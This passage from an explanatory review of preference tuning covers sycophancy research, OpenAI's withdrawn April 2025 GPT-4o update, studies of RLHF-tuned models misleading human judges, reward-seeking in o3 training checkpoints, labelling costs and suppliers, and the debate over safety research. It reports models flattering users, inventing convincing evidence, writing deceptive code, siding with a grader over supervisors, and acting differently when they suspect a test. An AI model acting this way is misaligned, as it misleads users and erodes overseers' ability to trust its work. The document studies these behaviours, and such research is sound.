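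Presentation also seems to affect votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. After adjusting for other features, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. The same increase in vocabulary variety went with 17% higher odds. These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

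Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. Adjusting for bold text and length can also remove real differences in quality, because bold text can help a reader and a longer answer may be more complete. The researchers recommend publishing the two rankings side by side. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, adds that voters may favour models that respond quickly.

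People can also manipulate a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) discusses doing so through strategic votes, strategic prompts and extra models. Strategic prompts work because every vote counts equally. For example, supporters of a model that writes good poetry could raise its rank by submitting many requests for poems.

### Agreeing with the user

People may prefer a response because it agrees with them, whether they vote on a website or work for a developer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers if the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong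 answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

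The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the user. It scored the sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts.

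Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. With best-of-n sampling from another model, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. The study is good evidence that preference data can reward sycophancy, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from that data.

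### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

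OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often indicates a real mistake, but users may also give a thumbs-up to a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

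Before release, the update went through several kinds of test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI did not have one |

The expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had favourable numbers and released the update despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

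The user trial had much the same weakness as testing a model with the labellers who trained it. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between responses, and how much people used ChatGPT. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their votes will do well on these measures by being sycophantic. In this process, only the expert testers judged the model's behaviour without relying on those votes or a fixed set of tests.

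The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try updates early and describe known limitations when it announces an update. Its explanation is plausible but came out only days after the rollback. The company gave no measurements and did not report retraining the model without the user votes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed to the problem.

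### What researchers have measured since

Reward models were still prone to sycophancy in 2026. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggests an answer. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion made it favour the wrong answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The researchers tried removing the part of each model's internal activity associated with agreement. This cut the rate on one test from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another.

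In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question how much sycophancy comes from human judgements. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table compares the responses people preferred with the ones they rejected.

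| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more (%) | Agreed equally (%) | Agreed less (%) | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The last column covers claims about morals or personal relationships that the model judged to be wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not generally reward flattery, and that the result depends on who is judging, what they see and what question they answer.

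Human feedback may still be responsible. The study measured the labels but did not train models on them, and optimisation can turn a weak tendency into a strong one, as it did with length. The researchers also acknowledge that if most users in the data are right, a model could learn to agree with everyone. Both this study and the 2023 study found modest effects in Anthropic's data, and the two teams disagree mainly over how to interpret them.

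AI feedback can also encourage sycophancy. The Meta team picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model judge favour agreement, including empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model with rubrics based on them. Emphasising these values produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Emphasising randomly picked values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the experiment shows that a badly chosen rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not that a typical one does.

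Personal information had the largest effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. The Meta result supports that suspicion, although it used invented users and single responses. Testing a model without memory or a profile can therefore underestimate how sycophantic it will be in a product that uses them.

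### Wrong answers that convince people

An evaluator who doesn't want flattery can still miss a mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning makes mistakes harder to spot. They tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

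| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong responses accepted before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved of more responses after tuning, although the share of correct responses barely changed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the last two columns only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The tuned story model produced more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The tuned programming model produced code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly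 longer on these programs, so their extra mistakes were not due to less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward model never received the story, so it could not distinguish true arguments from ones that only sounded true. The program also cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The policy could still learn to argue convincingly, but it had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

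Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. With the new model but the old restrictions, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

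They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. Their criticism therefore doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these tuned models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when a reward model can't check the facts. The same problem can arise when labellers judge material they lack the time or knowledge to check.

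Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish between feedback from paid labellers and feedback from users. Labellers can be instructed to check facts and usually have no personal stake in the answer. A user who gives a thumbs-up may have just been flattered or misled by the response.

### Doing what the grader rewards

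Even an accurate judge sees only the model's behaviour. A model that does what its developers want will act the same as one that does what it expects a grader to reward, whenever both aims call for the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two models apart.

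The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They call the model reward-seeking if a copy did what the grader supposedly preferred rather than what the leaders supposedly preferred.

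They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The figures are the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing (%) | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
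| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The team found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leaders instead, the results changed little during the run. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party for each model.

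The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because describing the grader in a prompt can reveal to the models that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. A reward-seeking model could pass an ordinary safety test in the same way, then behave differently when it did not expect to be graded.

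The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so these results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also concern automated grading of code, not reward models trained on human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot tuned by RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test this.

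## What the work costs and who can do it

A university group with a few hundred thousand dollars could now repeat OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. Tuning a general assistant on experts' judgements costs far more, and only a few companies have the money, models and users to do all of it.

### What the early studies relied on

The basic method was public from 2017, but the language studies also drew on resources that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Stiennon and colleagues started from models already trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text. Tuning the policy with 6.7 billion parameters then took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 days of work by one GPU, the type of chip used to train these models. The run covered a million summaries, at about 28 seconds of GPU time each. Labelling took thousands of hours, and the researchers spent a lot of their own time keeping its quality high.

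The paper has nine authors, but the project needed many other people. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank one colleague for helping to hire labellers, four for training and testing the pretrained models, six "and many others" for the computing infrastructure, and another for writing fast low-level GPU code. The four who worked on the pretrained models are also the first four authors on the GPT-3 paper. The acknowledgements also list 36 contractors. The team built its own labelling website as well.

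To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed a product whose customers typed in real requests, which is hard to buy. They also needed a large pretrained model, and they had GPT-3. Tuning its largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining it. (A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion calculations per second.) Preference tuning therefore added less than 2% to the computing bill of a company that had already paid for pretraining, but a group without a large model could not start. Models that anyone can download have since removed this obstacle for most research.

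### A budget for 60,000 comparisons

This example budget uses assumed prices. Suppose a team collects 60,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than OpenAI did in 2020, and each takes five minutes, for a total of 5,000 hours. Repeating 15% of the comparisons to check quality raises the total to 5,750 hours, which costs about $144,000 at $25 an hour. A tuning run of 320 GPU-days at $2 per GPU-hour adds about $15,000.

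The labels cost over nine times as much as the run, but salaries could cost more than both. Three researchers earning $200,000 each would add $600,000 a year. The computing figure also excludes failed runs, trials of different settings and the reward models. OpenAI trained up to ten versions of a reward model to keep one. But GPUs have become much faster since 2020, so the same run would now take fewer GPU-days.

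Expert pay changes the budget most. The next table uses the same 60,000 comparisons and 15% repeats, with 2026 rates from the section on recruiting labellers. The last column assumes that a supplier keeps a third of what the client pays, about the share Mercor keeps.

| Labellers | Minutes per comparison | Hours | Pay per hour | Paid to labellers | Price to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 5,750 | $25 | $144,000 | $216,000 |
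| Experts at Mercor's average rate | 5 | 5,750 | $86 | $495,000 | $742,000 |
| Experts at Mercor's average rate | 30 | 34,500 | $86 | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Lawyers at the highest advertised rate | 30 | 34,500 | $400 | $13.8 million | $20.7 million |

Half an hour is a guess, but checking a long legal or medical answer could easily take that long. Few teams would buy 60,000 comparisons at that price. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract. At Mercor's average rate, that would buy about 6,700 half-hour comparisons, roughly as many as the HelpSteer2 preference data contains.

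Larger models cost more to tune. If the computing cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, tuning a 70-billion-parameter policy on a million summaries of at most 48 tokens each would take about 3,300 GPU-days, or $160,000. A chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 20 times as long to generate as one of those summaries, which could push the cost of a run above a million dollars, although newer chips and software would reduce it.

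Money also doesn't guarantee usable labels. In Lambert's account, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer throws out more of the early batches, while both sides are still settling the instructions. It hopes the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training software isn't ready by then has to keep paying for comparisons of responses from models it doesn't trust. Buyers have to book mathematics and programming labellers weeks ahead. Suppliers favour large or famous clients, and some have delivered what they promised only after a client threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

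This is one practitioner's experience, but it suggests that a newcomer pays more per usable label than an established laboratory, which can spread the cost of its software and mistakes over many contracts.

### The companies that sell human judgement

Mercor, which recruits experts, has grown very quickly. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that its revenue reached an annual rate of more than $2 billion in June 2026 and that its valuation doubled in about a year. Its chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. But The Star reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, so most of the five million have probably signed up without getting regular work.

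No leading laboratory publishes what it spends on human data, but the revenue of Mercor, one supplier, gives a rough indication. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of that, or $560 million, came from companies that build large general-purpose models. This is almost 4,000 times the total paid to general labellers in the example budget. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab.

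The figures are second-hand, but they fit what other outlets have reported. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be $1.3 billion a year at the June rate. The $4 million a day in The Star's report comes to about $1.5 billion a year. But the money also buys rubrics, practice tasks and tests, and outsiders can't tell how much of it pays for preference comparisons.

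Surge AI specialises in human feedback and experts' preferences, so its business is closer to preference tuning in the narrow sense. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion the year before, without outside investors. Scale AI, the best-known labelling company, had less, with revenue of $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes.

Scale AI supplied labellers for all three of OpenAI's early language studies. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta got no voting power, as Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) notes, but rival laboratories still had reason to worry. Labellers need to compare responses from a developer's latest model, so their employer sees that model before the public does, along with instructions describing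 how the developer wants it to behave.

Several of Meta's competitors soon paused or ended their work with Scale. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, says that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. OpenAI also left, partly for reasons that predated Meta's deal. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) said that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had already been moving to suppliers of more specialised data.

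It is hard to tell how much the deal damaged Scale. A month later, the company cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors also lost their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. The chief executive blamed earlier over-expansion. By November 2025, the finance chief was saying the data business had grown every month since the deal, which could be true even if it had first shrunk sharply. Scale has since turned towards building AI applications for companies and governments. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the applications business is on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. In December 2026, Scale laid off dozens more people from the team that serves the leading laboratories, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal,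 2026).

Meta kept looking for labels after taking its stake. It was also a client of Mercor, but suspended that work after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted some of its own engineers to label data, which contributed to a revolt in a unit of 6,500 people. Few other companies could consider using such expensive staff as labellers.

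Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary companies as well, which gives Foody an interest in persuading them to tune their own models. He argues that a business can start from a capable open model and tune it for its own work with a fraction of a leading laboratory's resources. That is plausible for a narrow task, because the business needs fewer kinds of prompts and already employs people who can judge the answers.

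### Doing it without such a budget

The cheapest approach is to reuse someone else's labels. Anthropic published the comparisons from its 2022 study, and OpenAI published those from its summarisation study. Google researchers used both to compare human labels with AI labels, and the developers of DPO tested their method on both. Researchers at Meta later used Anthropic's data, among other datasets, to study how much sycophancy comes from human judgements. A small team can use published labels to reproduce the training steps and analyse what the labellers preferred, but it can't ask the labellers why they chose a response, have them judge a new model's responses, or run further rounds of collection. The data also reflects the original labellers' habits.

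OpenAssistant, an open project organised largely online, tried to replace paid labellers with volunteers. In 2023, it released over 161,000 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 people who wrote both sides of the conversations, rated messages and ranked alternative replies. The data could therefore support both supervised fine-tuning and a reward model. This came close to the data collection for InstructGPT, with almost nothing spent on wages. But the project couldn't choose its labellers. Most of those who answered its survey were men, and the respondents' median age was 26. It also couldn't assign people to dull or difficult subjects, or count on them to return every week to judge a new policy. The project closed later in 2023.

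AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project from 2023, replaced human labellers with language models to support research on tuning methods, which requires many repeated experiments. The simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones, and methods that did well with simulated labels also did well with real ones. At first, the simulated labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt and were too consistent to reproduce the over-optimisation that appeared when the researchers trained on human labels. To reproduce it, the researchers had to use several simulated labellers and reverse a quarter of the choices at random. Researchers could therefore use AlpacaFarm to decide which algorithm to try, but not to discover a preference that the simulated labellers lacked.

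The Allen Institute for AI uses AI feedback to build general-purpose models. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated responses from several models, including Tulu's own, so the team could get fresh labels on its current policy without hiring anyone. For Olmo 3, the institute often used no judge. It paired a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model and treated the larger model's response as better. The institute publishes its data, code and models, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat nearly the whole process. But these recipes depend on models that richer companies built, and the judgements carry those models' biases. Relying on AI labels probably does little harm on ordinary tasks, but more where developers don't yet know what people want.

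NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections come closest to what the large laboratories do. The company paid labelling firms for tens of thousands of human judgements, checked them, and published the results for anyone to use. The labellers judged responses from models that existed at the time, so the data becomes outdated as other developers' models change. Open research also depends heavily on this one donor. NVIDIA is among the richest companies in the world and sells the chips that other developers use for training, so it gains when more of them can tune models. A university has no comparable way to recover the cost.

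Together, these projects have reproduced almost every step of preference tuning, but none has kept paid, trained people judging each new version of a leading model, as Meta did for 14 weeks with Llama 2. Meta collected an average of 101,000 comparisons a week, which would take about 210 people working full time if each comparison took five minutes.

### What developers no longer publish

In 2020, OpenAI published its human comparisons of summaries, a detailed account of its labelling, and code for running its 1.3-billion-parameter models. OpenAssistant released its rankings, guidelines, labelling software and chat models. Lambert's statement that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it is therefore too strong if taken literally. But OpenAI's models only summarised text, and hardly anyone would choose either project's models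 as a general assistant in 2026.

NVIDIA's work is a harder test of Lambert's claim. Its researchers described how they collected HelpSteer2-Preference and released a chat model tuned with it, but they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model, which Meta had already tuned on private preference data. The claim therefore holds up much better for current general-purpose models if "fully open" covers every round of preference tuning.

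Commercial developers disclose even less about the people involved. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models almost stopped describing labellers' backgrounds or training after 2022. Exceptions include Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, which described the tests used to select labellers, and NVIDIA's comparison of the habits of workers from different labelling firms. OpenAI followed the general pattern. In 2022, it published its labellers' nationalities, ages and education, along with its screening test, but a year later its report on GPT-4 withheld the training method and the construction of the dataset, citing competition and safety.

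Lambert notes that suppliers' standard contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data, so a developer who wants to publish it has to negotiate for permission. Workers often don't know whose model they are training.

Some secrecy is fair because labellers have a right to privacy and a full set of instructions could help people get around a model's safeguards. A company can still publish how many people judged its model, what countries they came from, how it trained them and how often they agreed. Without those facts, outsiders who find a bias in a model can't tell whether it came from the labellers, the question they answered or a later stage of training.

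### Should safety researchers build it?

Many of the people who developed preference tuning did so because they worried about more powerful AI. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a summariser's mistakes are fairly harmless and easy to spot, but that more capable systems would make subtler and more dangerous ones. Paul Christiano, who led their team, had also led the 2017 work on robots and games. AI companies had most of the resources this research needed, so researchers who wanted to do it had a strong reason to join one.

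Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called for this kind of work in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She proposed that researchers take tasks on which a model may already have more knowledge than the people supervising it, such as giving medical advice, and find ways for those people to get its best answer. Experts could then check whether the method had worked. Cotra argued that this would reveal practical problems early and build the skills and tools researchers will need once no expert can check the answers. She considered the summarisation study one of the closest existing examples.

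The main objection is that preference tuning also made language models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a surge of investment and competition. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argue that safety researchers helped start this race, leaving less time to solve the harder problems. On this view, making a model pleasant to use is mainly product development, and companies would have paid for it without help from people concerned about safety.

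Christiano replied to such criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as the simplest method that might work, and thought researchers had to get it running before they could study where it fails and develop something better. He thought its commercial effect was small, because imitation and other simple techniques would have fixed many of the same problems, and companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought that holding it back might have led people to underestimate what models could do, and then to a more sudden jump when someone released a better-tuned one.

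The InstructGPT results partly support both sides of the disagreement over commercial effects. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation, so preference tuning made a noticeable difference to what customers got. But the imitation model could already follow instructions. Nobody knows whether a ChatGPT trained only by imitation would have been as popular, and the disagreement depends largely on that.

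It is also uncertain how soon other companies would have developed the method themselves. Anthropic was using it on a large scale by 2022, but this is weak evidence that the method would have spread without OpenAI's safety researchers, because several of them had founded or joined Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote the 2020 summarisation paper.

Critics say companies would have paid for the work anyway, which weakens their other charge, that safety researchers sped it up. If companies were about to do the work, the researchers sped it up only a little, and the benefit of having them do it was also small. Both criticisms can be true only if the researchers brought the method forward by enough to matter, but not by enough to learn much that was useful for safety.

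Someone who wants to improve basic preference tuning has less reason to join a company in 2026 than in 2020. Outsiders can download capable models, reuse published comparisons and run DPO on a modest budget. Some useful criticism requires even fewer resources. Chandna and colleagues found the errors in the study of misleading models by examining its code. Access still matters for studying how training changes a leading model. The work on reward-seeking needed versions of o3 saved during OpenAI's training run, which no outsider could have recreated. Apollo Research took part as an independent organisation, so researchers can sometimes get such access without becoming employees, but only with the company's consent.
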